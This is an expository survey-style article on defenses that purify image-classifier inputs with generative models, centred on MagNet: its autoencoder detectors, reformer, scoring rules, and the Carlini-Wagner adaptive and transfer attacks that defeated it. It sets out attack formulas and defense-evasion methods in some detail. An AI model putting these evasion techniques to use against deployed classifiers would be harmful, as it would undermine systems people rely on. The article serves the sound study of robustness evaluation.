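# Projecting inputs onto generative models as a defense against adversarial examples: MagNet, APE-GAN, guided denoisers, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

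## Adversarial examples and the idea of projecting inputs onto the data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning system gets it wrong, while a person still sees what was there before. The best-known examples are photographs given to image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in pixel values and output one label from a fixed list. A classifier may correctly label a picture of a panda, then label it a gibbon with high confidence after a change to the pixels too small to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues and Battista Biggio and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, still count it among the main obstacles to trusting such systems in practice.

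From 2017 on, one family of defenses left the classifier unchanged and modified its input. Each passed the image through a model of normal images to try to remove the attacker's changes before the classifier ran. The main systems were MagNet, APE-GAN, the high-level representation guided denoiser, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. They used different models but shared an assumption about where natural images lie among all possible images. How well that assumption holds depends a good deal on what the attacker can do, so the definitions come first.

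### Measuring the change

An image is a list x of n numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in color), with true label y. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that changes a machine classifier's answer but not a human annotator's. Researchers cannot compute the human's answer for millions of images, so they use a distance instead. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts x′ as adversarial if the classifier mislabels it and its distance from x is at most some small ε, called the perturbation budget. This definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows.

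The distance is usually one of three norms of the difference δ = x′ − x:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however large the difference.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|. An L∞ budget lets the attacker touch every pixel, but none by more than ε.

None of them matches human perception well. Carlini and colleagues call the whole approach "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend it by arguing that a system that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

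Perturbation sizes are easy to misread because papers use different units. Some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 8 on the first scale equals 0.031 on the second. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also normalizes L2 distances by the number of pixels. Its figure of 0.005 is therefore not comparable with the L2 distances of around 2 that other papers report for MNIST, the standard set of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

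A defense can be scored in two ways. The first is to fix the budget and measure robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried (clean accuracy is the share it gets right with no attack). The second is to let the attack run until it succeeds and record the distortion, the size of the change it needed. Both methods in principle require a perfect attack, which nobody has, so measured robustness is only an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

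### How attacks find the change

Training a network means computing how a penalty, the loss L, varies with the network's weights and adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker runs the same calculation on the pixels, to raise it. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

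The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It requires one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, it raised a simple MNIST classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes to an input can change a classifier's output so much. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum w·x of its n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. If the weights are all of equal size, random changes of ±ε typically shift the sum by only εm√n. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, the chosen change is then √784 = 28 times as effective as a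 random one of the same size.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π returns the result to the nearest point within the budget. (The "projection" in the attack's name concerns the budget only, and has nothing to do with projecting onto the data.) Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. The same loop also goes by the name of basic iterative method, or BIM. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, use that name, and at a budget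 of 8 out of 255 their version takes ten steps of size 1.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. For a chosen wrong label t, its L2 version solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), with h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′) is the vector of logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The term h is positive as long as some other label outscores t, so lowering it pushes the image into class t, while minimizing ‖δ‖₂² keeps the change small. The constant c balances the two terms, and a binary search finds a good value for each image. A change of variables, x + δ = ½(tanh(v) + 1), keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 while leaving v unconstrained. Raising κ requires the network to misclassify the image with more confidence,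 which increases the distortion but makes the image more likely to fool other networks as well.

Using logits instead of probabilities matters because probabilities saturate. They hardly respond to small changes near a clean image but respond sharply close to the decision boundary, so no single value of c works along the whole path. Carlini and Wagner demonstrated the attack on defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack succeeded on every image.

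### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole system, and in a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals. Papers define these terms differently when a classifier has a separate defense in front of it, so two papers can both report white-box robustness and have tested quite different things. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) assume that the attacker always knows the classifier, and use the terms only for what the attacker knows about the defense. Their black-box attacker doesn't know the defense's parameters. Their gray-box attacker doesn't either, but knows the defense's structure, training data and training procedure. Their white-box attacker knows all of these and the parameters. Song and colleagues use "white-box" to mean access to the classifier's weights, without implying any knowledge of the purifier. Athalye and colleagues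 use it to mean full access to both the classifier and the defense, except for any random numbers the defense draws while running.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, security engineers assume that the attacker knows a system's design, and they keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle almost as strictly to adversarial examples.

Whether a defense works usually depends on whether the attack takes it into account. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack targets the complete defended system. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) compared the two on ten published methods for detecting adversarial inputs. One method, by Grosse and colleagues, retrained the classifier with an additional label for adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the images that Carlini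 and Wagner's attack had produced against the original network. When they ran the same attack on the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

An attacker without access to the defender's parameters can often still succeed with a transfer attack, by training a substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting images on the real target. Defenses can fail even when their designers tried to test them adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen such defenses from leading conferences.

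### The manifold hypothesis

An image made of 784 random pixel values looks like gray static, and one could generate such images for a very long time without producing a recognizable digit. Images of digits fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. They are also connected locally, since one can tilt a 7 slightly, thicken it or shift it and still have a 7. The manifold hypothesis combines these observations by holding that natural data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that "manifold" is used loosely here, since nothing guarantees that the data form a manifold in the mathematical sense.

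The number of dimensions of that surface is the data's intrinsic dimension. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbors. This works because the number of neighbors within a given radius grows faster with the radius when the surface has more dimensions. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each. To check the method, they generated images from a model in which only ten numbers could vary, and the estimates settled around ten.

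Other methods give very different estimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to MNIST images of the digit 1 alone and got values from about 8 to about 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) put MNIST as a whole at 97. All of these values are far below 784, which is consistent with the claim that the region is thin, but nobody can say very precisely how thin it is. Its finer geometry is even harder to measure. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) describe the geometry of real datasets as only coarsely measurable, so they built artificial image families with known geometry.

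The data may also lie on more than one surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that intrinsic dimension differs from class to class in common datasets, which fits several separate surfaces better than a single one. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) relates this to the idea that images of different classes lie on disconnected pieces.

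The defenses of 2017 were based on this hypothesis. A classifier is trained only on natural images, so training constrains its answers on the surface and leaves them more or less arbitrary elsewhere. An attacker who can make small changes to an image in any direction will find a nearby point off the surface where the classifier is wrong. Moving that point back to the nearest point on the surface should bring it close to the original image, where the classifier can be trusted. Separate surfaces for separate classes would help, because an image pushed slightly off the surface of 3s is still closest to that surface.

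Meng and Chen start from the premise that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold with high probability. Song and colleagues propose that they lie mostly in regions where the training distribution has little probability mass. As evidence, they found that a model trained only on clean images assigned markedly lower likelihoods to adversarial ones. But the model also assigned lower likelihoods to images with random noise, which reduced the classifier's accuracy far less, so being off the manifold is evidently not enough to cause an error. The evidence also doesn't rule out errors on the manifold. Meng and Chen's framework is poorly suited to account for those errors because their definition of an adversarial example excludes anything that could occur naturally.

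Projection also requires each input to have a single nearest point on the surface. An input may have more than one where the surface bends sharply or two parts of it pass close together. The reach of a surface is the largest distance within which every point has exactly one nearest point on it. Projection is well defined for perturbations smaller than the reach of the image manifold, but no one knows its value for real images.

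### The defended system

The defended system passes an input x through a purifier g and then a classifier f, computing f(g(x)). A good purifier moves adversarial images towards natural ones and leaves natural images nearly unchanged, so that g(x) ≈ x and accuracy on clean images stays high. The purifier can be added to a classifier already in use without retraining it.

Projection also has a weakness that Meng and Chen acknowledged from the start. The composite f(g(x)) is still an imperfect classifier, so it has adversarial examples of its own. If g is smooth, an attacker can compute gradients through g and f together and run PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack as before. Some purifiers give no useful gradients, which stops these attacks but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and get around them with BPDA, which substitutes a simple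 approximation for g when computing gradients.

Since nobody has the true surface of natural images, g has to work with a learned one. Three kinds of model supplied it.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into an internal code, usually shorter than the image, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training minimizes the difference between input and output over a set of normal images. If the code is short, the network cannot simply copy its input and has to exploit regularities in the images, so the decoder's possible outputs form an approximate surface of natural images. To purify a suspect image, the autoencoder processes it in a single pass, and the output replaces the original. The size of the difference between the two, called the reconstruction error, roughly measures how far the input lay from the surface.

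A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). G trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The images G can produce form a surface with no more dimensions than z has entries. The GAN that Pope and colleagues used for their check turns 128 numbers into images of 49,152 pixel values. A standard GAN has no encoder, so projecting an image x onto the surface means searching for the code z whose image G(z) is closest to x.

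An autoregressive density model works with probabilities and has no explicit surface. It takes the pixels in a fixed order, row by row, and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of the predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a generative model that gives an exact likelihood for any image, which GANs do not. It moves an input back toward the data by changing pixels within a small range to raise that likelihood.

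### A linear example

A simple example shows what projection can and cannot do. Suppose images have 784 pixels and all natural images lie in a flat 49-dimensional subspace. The ideal purifier is the orthogonal projection P, which keeps the part of an input that lies in the subspace and discards the part perpendicular to it. Natural images pass through unchanged.

Random noise with independent values of mean zero and variance σ² in each pixel has an expected squared length of 784σ². Projection keeps 49 of the 784 independent directions, which reduces the expected squared length to 49σ², so the noise shrinks to about √(49/784) = 1/4 of its original length. But projection doesn't change a perturbation δ chosen inside the subspace (Pδ = δ), so δ reaches the classifier at full strength.

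Let the classifier be linear too, with score w·x, and let the attacker change the input by at most ε in L2 norm. Without the purifier, the best perturbation points along w and shifts the score by ε‖w‖. With the purifier, the score becomes w·Px, which equals (Pw)·x, so the best perturbation points along Pw and shifts the score by ε‖Pw‖. Suppose that ‖Pw‖ is half of ‖w‖. The oblivious attack, which still points along w, then shifts the score by a quarter of the original amount, and the adaptive attack shifts it by half. A defender who tested only the oblivious attack would therefore report that the purifier reduces the effect of attacks fourfold, although it reduces the effect of the best attack only twofold.

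How much of w lies inside the subspace depends on training. Each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of some training image to w. Those images all lie in the subspace, so the part of w outside it keeps its random initial values. An attacker can exploit that part by perturbing the input along it, and projection removes such perturbations, as the argument for these defenses predicts. But the classifier learned the part inside the subspace to tell the classes apart, and projection leaves perturbations along that part unchanged.

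Carlini and Wagner ran nearly this experiment on real digits in their study of detectors. They used principal component analysis, which finds the flat subspace that captures most of the variation in a dataset, to project MNIST images onto a limited number of dimensions and back into pixels. They then trained a convolutional network, the standard design for images, on the result. With 25 or more dimensions the network reached 99% accuracy, but it was no harder to attack than a convolutional network with no projection.

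A flat subspace is a crude model of digits because it contains many images that don't look like digits, so this result leaves open whether a tighter, curved surface would do better. But a smooth surface looks flat close up, so projecting onto it also cancels small steps away from it and leaves small steps along it unchanged. The defense therefore depends on whether steps along the surface can fool the classifier, and later experiments found adversarial examples there.

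## MagNet: rejecting or repairing inputs with autoencoders

MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, learns only from normal images, so the defender doesn't have to guess what an attack will look like. Meng and Chen thought that training on adversarial examples, as some earlier detectors did, limited a detector to one kind of attack. For instance, a detector by Metzen and colleagues rejected many normal images when trained on slight perturbations, and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones.

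Meng and Chen gave two reasons why a classifier gets adversarial examples wrong. Some of these inputs lie far from the data manifold, but the classifier has to label them anyway. For example, a digit classifier must output one of ten digits even for a picture with no digit in it. Other inputs lie just off the manifold, where the classifier generalizes poorly. MagNet uses detectors to reject the distant inputs and a purifier, called the reformer, to move the nearby ones back toward the manifold. It is named after a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

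MagNet first passes an input x to its detectors. If any detector rejects x, MagNet returns no label. If they all accept it, the reformer replaces x with a reconstruction ae(x), which the classifier then labels. Each additional detector can catch more attacks but can also reject more normal images.

### Detecting by reconstruction error

The first kind of detector is an autoencoder with a threshold. It computes

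E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

and rejects x if this reconstruction error, which serves as an estimate of the distance between x and the manifold, is too large.

A lower threshold catches smaller perturbations but rejects more clean images. Meng and Chen chose an acceptable false positive rate and set the threshold as low as that rate allowed on a validation set of clean images. For MNIST the rate was 0.1% per detector, so at most five of the 5,000 validation images could exceed a detector's threshold. This procedure requires no adversarial examples, but it also doesn't measure how many attacks the detector will catch.

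The choice of norm affects which reconstruction errors count as large. Consider two reconstructions of a 784-pixel digit, one wrong by 0.5 in a single pixel and the other wrong by 0.01 in every pixel. In L1, which adds up the absolute differences, the errors are 0.5 and 7.84, so the second is much larger. In L2 they are 0.5 and 0.28, so the first is larger. On MNIST, Meng and Chen used one detector with the L1 norm and another with the L2 norm.

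*MedFedPure* (2025), a system for medical images, also measures reconstruction error, but it repairs the inputs with the largest errors, which MagNet would reject. It repairs them with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise in many small steps. It flags a fixed percentage of each dataset instead of using a fixed threshold, so it flags some inputs even when nobody is attacking.

### Detecting by a change in the classifier's output

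A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an input lies near the manifold, as the survey *Security Matters* (2018) notes. An autoencoder that copies images accurately may also copy a small perturbation. Meng and Chen observed that even then, the classifier's output could change a lot between x and its reconstruction ae(x), and they built a second kind of detector based on this change.

Let P = f(x) be the classifier's probabilities for the original input and Q = f(ae(x)) its probabilities for the reconstruction. The detector computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

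JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when no label has positive probability under both. For a normal image, ae(x) is close to x, so the two outputs should be nearly the same. For an adversarial image, the reconstruction may remove enough of the perturbation to change the output. The detector rejects x if the divergence exceeds a threshold, which Meng and Chen again set from the false positive rate on clean images.

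The first version of this detector had a numerical problem. A classifier turns its logits Z into probabilities with the softmax function, and when one logit is far ahead of the rest, its probability is almost exactly 1. If the same label dominates before and after reconstruction, P and Q look identical even if the label's lead has shrunk considerably. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a temperature T greater than 1:

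Pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two labels, and the reconstruction cuts the wrong label's lead from 20 to 10. At T = 1, the wrong label's probability is above 0.9999 before and after reconstruction, and the divergence is about 0.00002. At T = 10, its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and the divergence is about 0.02, roughly a thousand times as large. Low temperatures worked better against low-confidence attacks and high temperatures against high-confidence ones, so Meng and Chen used two of these detectors on color photographs, with T = 10 and T = 40.

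This kind of detector uses the classifier only at test time and only through its outputs, so the same autoencoder can work with different classifiers without retraining.

### The reformer

The reformer is also an autoencoder. Its basic training loss is the mean squared error over N normal images:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖x − ae(x)‖₂²

Nothing in this loss refers to an attack. Meng and Chen expected the reformer to remove perturbations anyway, because a network fitted to normal images should output something close to a normal image even when its input is slightly off. They contrasted this with simply adding random noise, which might also disrupt a perturbation but changes normal and adversarial images alike, with no tendency to move either toward the data. (They also proposed training several reformers and choosing one at random for each input, to hinder attackers who know the design.)

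The networks are tiny. The MNIST reformer has five convolutional layers, the first four with three filters each and the last with one. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 × 3, that the network applies at every position in the image. The reformer has about 310 trainable numbers, while the classifier it protects has hundreds of thousands. The autoencoder for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes, has three layers and about 250 trainable numbers.

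These sizes limit what the networks can learn about the data. The MNIST reformer compresses 784 pixel values into 588 numbers, still far more than the 7 to 13 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for the digits. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder doesn't compress, since its inner layers hold as many numbers as the image. Meng and Chen added slight Gaussian noise to its inputs during training so that it had to learn to remove noise rather than copy. Each pixel of its output depends only on the 7 × 7 patch of input around it. It can learn what small patches of a photograph usually look like, but it cannot represent the shape of an airplane, so it probably works more like a trained smoothing filter than like projection onto a surface of natural images.

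On MNIST, Meng and Chen also examined perturbations from the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack before and after reforming. The perturbations had no obvious pattern at first, but the differences from the original image that remained after reforming followed the shape of the digit, which suggests that they came largely from the autoencoder's imprecision.

### Results against attackers who ignore the defense

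Meng and Chen's main tests used oblivious attacks, and any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. The attacks included FGSM, BIM, the Carlini-Wagner attacks and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps toward the nearest decision boundary.

On MNIST, MagNet used the reformer and two reconstruction-error detectors. On CIFAR-10, it used the reformer, one reconstruction-error detector and the two divergence detectors. The table gives the percentage of images handled correctly; pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.

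| Attack | MNIST, no defense | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.1 | 90.6 | 86.8 |
| BIM, L∞, ε = 0.01 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
| BIM, L2, ε = 0.5 | 86.7 | 99.2 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 19.1 | 99.4 | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 |

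The Carlini-Wagner rows are the most informative, because those attacks fooled the undefended classifier every time. Some of the other MNIST tests were very mild. FGSM with an L∞ perturbation of 0.01, which is less than three gray levels out of 255, left the undefended classifier with 91.1% accuracy, so MagNet's perfect score on that test is little evidence of its strength.

MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen set the three CIFAR-10 detectors to reject at most 0.5%, 1% and 1% of clean images, so rejections should explain no more than about 2.5 points of the drop. The rest presumably came from the reformer changing some clean images enough for the classifier to mislabel them.

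Meng and Chen acknowledged that MagNet might have done well only because the attacks were too weak. Carlini and Wagner (2017) soon confirmed this in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, using an attack designed for the defense. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained MagNet with the published architecture and parameters and could not match the original results even against oblivious attacks.

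### What counts as a correct answer

Meng and Chen count an adversarial example as handled correctly if MagNet either rejects it or gives it the right label, so the table's percentages for attacked images are not ordinary accuracies. Rejecting a normal image counts as an error.

This rule is defensible because rejecting an attacked image prevents a misclassification. But two systems with the same combined score can differ greatly in how many images they label correctly. If the detectors reject 70% of attacked images and the classifier correctly labels 70% of the remaining 30%, the score is 91%, although only 21% of the images receive a correct label. A detector that rejected everything would score 100% under attack, and only the accuracy on clean images would reveal the problem.

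The CIFAR-10 results show the effect of rejections. When Meng and Chen raised the L∞ budget of BIM from 0.010 to 0.025, the undefended classifier's accuracy fell from 28.6% to 11.1%, but MagNet's score rose from 96.0% to 99.9%. With the L2 version, doubling the budget raised MagNet's score from 76.3% to 83.3%. Larger perturbations are harder for the reformer to repair but easier to detect, so the additional successes must be mostly rejections.

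Whether a defense should be penalized for rejecting an input depends on the application. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to step in. They also show that counting rejections as successes can hide how easily a defense is made to reject. A method called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST images and scored 75.5% on this measure at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but for 99.3% of the test images, a perturbation no larger than 0.02 could make it reject. They propose penalizing each rejection according to the size of the perturbation, with the highest penalty for rejecting images that are barely changed.

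One might still expect detection to be a much easier problem than correct classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector is robust on an image x up to distance ε, meaning that the system labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on x up to ε/2:

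1. Given an input x̂ within ε/2 of x, run the original system and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that it accepts, and return that input's label.

The search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any input the search finds lies within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so its label is correct. The search may take impossibly long for a real network, but it needs no more training data, and Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does.

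Tramèr's construction can be used to check whether a detector's results are plausible. MagNet scored 100.0% on CIFAR-10 against FGSM at ε = 0.05, with 86.8% clean accuracy. If that score held for every attack within the budget, the construction would yield a classifier with 86.8% robust accuracy at ε = 0.025, or about 6.4 out of 255. The best classifier that Tramèr cites for 2021, trained without additional data, reached about 79% at the smaller budget of 4 out of 255. Meng and Chen did not claim worst-case robustness, and the comparison shows why their figures are not evidence of it. When Tramèr applied the same check to 14 other published detectors, the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known, mainly because most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks.

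In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested MagNet's detection separately, as a baseline for their own detector. It correctly sorted CIFAR-10 images into clean and adversarial 81.0% of the time against PGD, but only 56.7% against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 44.7% against FGSM. Guessing would score about 50%. These results came from a different classifier and possibly different attack strengths, so they don't directly contradict the 2017 figures, but they suggest that MagNet's detection depends heavily on the setup. On PGD examples made against a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, its F1 score was 0.01 out of a possible 1, meaning it caught almost none of them.

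### The dip at medium confidence

The detectors and the reformer are each meant to stop attacks that the other misses, and Meng and Chen tested this by varying the confidence κ of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. At κ = 0 the attack only needs to push an image just across the decision boundary, so the perturbation is small and the reformer can often undo enough of it to move the image back across. At high κ the attack pushes the image deep into the wrong class, where a small correction no longer helps, but this takes a perturbation large enough for the detectors to catch.

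At medium confidence, the reformer is already failing and the detectors are not yet effective. Meng and Chen found that MagNet's CIFAR-10 score dipped in this range, which they called a "window of opportunity" for the attacker, but the score stayed above 80% at every confidence level they tested. On MNIST it stayed above 99% with no visible dip, which they attributed to the strength of the classifier and of MagNet on this easier task.

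The dip was much deeper in the retrained version. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, a study by largely the same group as the rerun by Lu and colleagues, report these scores for MagNet against the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack:

| Attack confidence κ | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (%) | 98.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
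| CIFAR-10 (%) | 80.1 | 50.3 | 48.0 | 62.9 | 72.3 |

The lowest MNIST score was 90.0%, at κ = 15. On CIFAR-10 the score recovered to 97.3% by κ = 80. A weaker classifier, with 86.9% clean accuracy instead of 90.6%, may explain part of the gap from the original CIFAR-10 results. But the researchers attacked only images that this classifier had labeled correctly, so its ordinary errors don't explain a score of 48.0%.

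An attacker can try several values of κ without knowing that MagNet exists, so the lowest point of the curve is a better measure of the defense than its score at any one setting.

Lu and colleagues also tried to remove the dip on MNIST. Adding two divergence detectors kept the score above 96% at every confidence level tested, but reduced clean accuracy from 99.1% to 97.8%. Increasing the number of filters per layer from 3 to 256 helped most between κ = 5 and κ = 25 and did not reduce clean accuracy. A larger autoencoder probably reproduces normal images more precisely, which allows a lower rejection threshold at the same false positive rate. Even with both changes, MagNet let through up to 66% of adversarial examples from an oblivious attack that also penalized L1 distortion.

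## MagNet's random choice of autoencoder and the transfer attack that defeated it

Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet could withstand an attacker who knows its parameters, since such an attacker can attack the autoencoder and classifier as a single network. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the reformer, every resulting image fooled the system. They didn't expect a better autoencoder to solve this. To have no adversarial examples, the combined system would have to agree with human judgment on nearly every input off the data manifold, and nobody knew how to build such a classifier.

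A defender can still try to make adversarial examples hard to find. Defensive distillation had failed to do this against attackers who knew the parameters, so Meng and Chen decided to keep the parameters secret.

### Parameters as a secret key

MagNet's random choice of autoencoder borrows an idea from cryptography. An attacker who knows exactly how a good cipher works still cannot read a message, because the only way to find the key is to try the possible keys, and there are far too many. In MagNet, the autoencoder's trained weights serve as the key. A gray-box attacker can repeat the training, but training starts from random weights and so produces different ones each time. The defender trains a large number of autoencoders and picks one at random for each session, or even for each image.

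To make the autoencoders differ more, Meng and Chen trained all n of them together with the loss

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), m(x)), where m(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ aeⱼ(x)

MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum penalizes each autoencoder for reproducing the image badly. The second rewards it for differing from the group's average output m(x), and α sets the size of the reward.

The reward turns out to be weak. Let eᵢ = aeᵢ(x) − x be the error of autoencoder i, and let ē be the average of these errors. Then Σ‖eᵢ‖² = n‖ē‖² + Σ‖eᵢ − ē‖², and the loss becomes, up to a constant factor,

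n‖ē‖² + (1 − α) Σ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Meng and Chen used α = 0.2. At that value, errors the autoencoders share count fully toward the loss, while errors they don't share count at 80% and so still increase it. The loss would be lowest if all the autoencoders reproduced every image perfectly, which would make their outputs identical. It also uses only normal images, so it doesn't measure whether an adversarial example for one autoencoder works on another.

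The defense assumes that the attacker cannot predict which autoencoder the defender will use and cannot feasibly produce one image that fools all the autoencoders. Meng and Chen offered an experiment rather than a theoretical analysis.

### The experiment with eight autoencoders

Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, separately for three epochs and then together for ten. The published Carlini-Wagner attack could handle only one network's decision, so they removed MagNet's detectors and kept the reformer. They also set the attack's confidence κ to 0, because MagNet relies on its detectors to stop high-confidence images. They attacked each of the eight autoencoders and tested the resulting images on all eight.

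When the defender used the same autoencoder that the attacker had targeted, accuracy was 0.0% in seven cases and 0.1% in the other. When the two differed, accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When the defender picked at random, it was between 80.3% and 81.7%. (The scores above 90% exceed the 89% that the system reached on clean images, presumably because Meng and Chen attacked only images that the classifier had labeled correctly.)

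The figure of about 81% follows from the other two. For example, the other seven autoencoders averaged 92.7% accuracy on images made against the first. A random choice picks the first autoencoder one time in eight, so the expected accuracy is 1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 92.7% = 81.1%, exactly the reported value. The result therefore depends entirely on how rarely adversarial examples transferred from one autoencoder to another.

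An attacker who can try repeatedly also succeeds more often than these averages. If the defender picks one of eight autoencoders at random for each query, and the attacker submits the same image eight times, the chance that at least one pick lands on the targeted autoencoder is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%. With 100 autoencoders it would be about 8%, so a larger collection helps as long as adversarial examples rarely transfer between autoencoders.

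The experiment favored the attacker in one respect, by providing the exact parameters of one of the defender's autoencoders. A gray-box attacker doesn't know the parameters of any of them. But each attack targeted a single autoencoder and only had to push the image just across the decision boundary. Such an image will often fail to fool a network with a slightly different boundary. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns against drawing conclusions from such failures, because an attack not optimized for transfer may fail even on a defense with no real robustness. Meng and Chen did not try to fool several autoencoders at once, so they had not tested their second assumption.

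### Training copies of the defense

Carlini and Wagner made that attempt later in 2017. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender used, and searched for a single small change that worked on all their copies. For a chosen wrong label t, their attack solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

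ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Each term of ℓ_c is the loss h of the original Carlini-Wagner attack, computed on the output of one local copy Rⱼ of the reformer. A term stops changing once label t leads by κ, so the attack concentrates on the copies for which t does not yet have that lead. Dⱼ is the score of a local detector and τⱼ is its threshold, so ℓ_d is zero once every local detector accepts the image. Adding ℓ_d solved the problem that had led Meng and Chen to remove the detectors.

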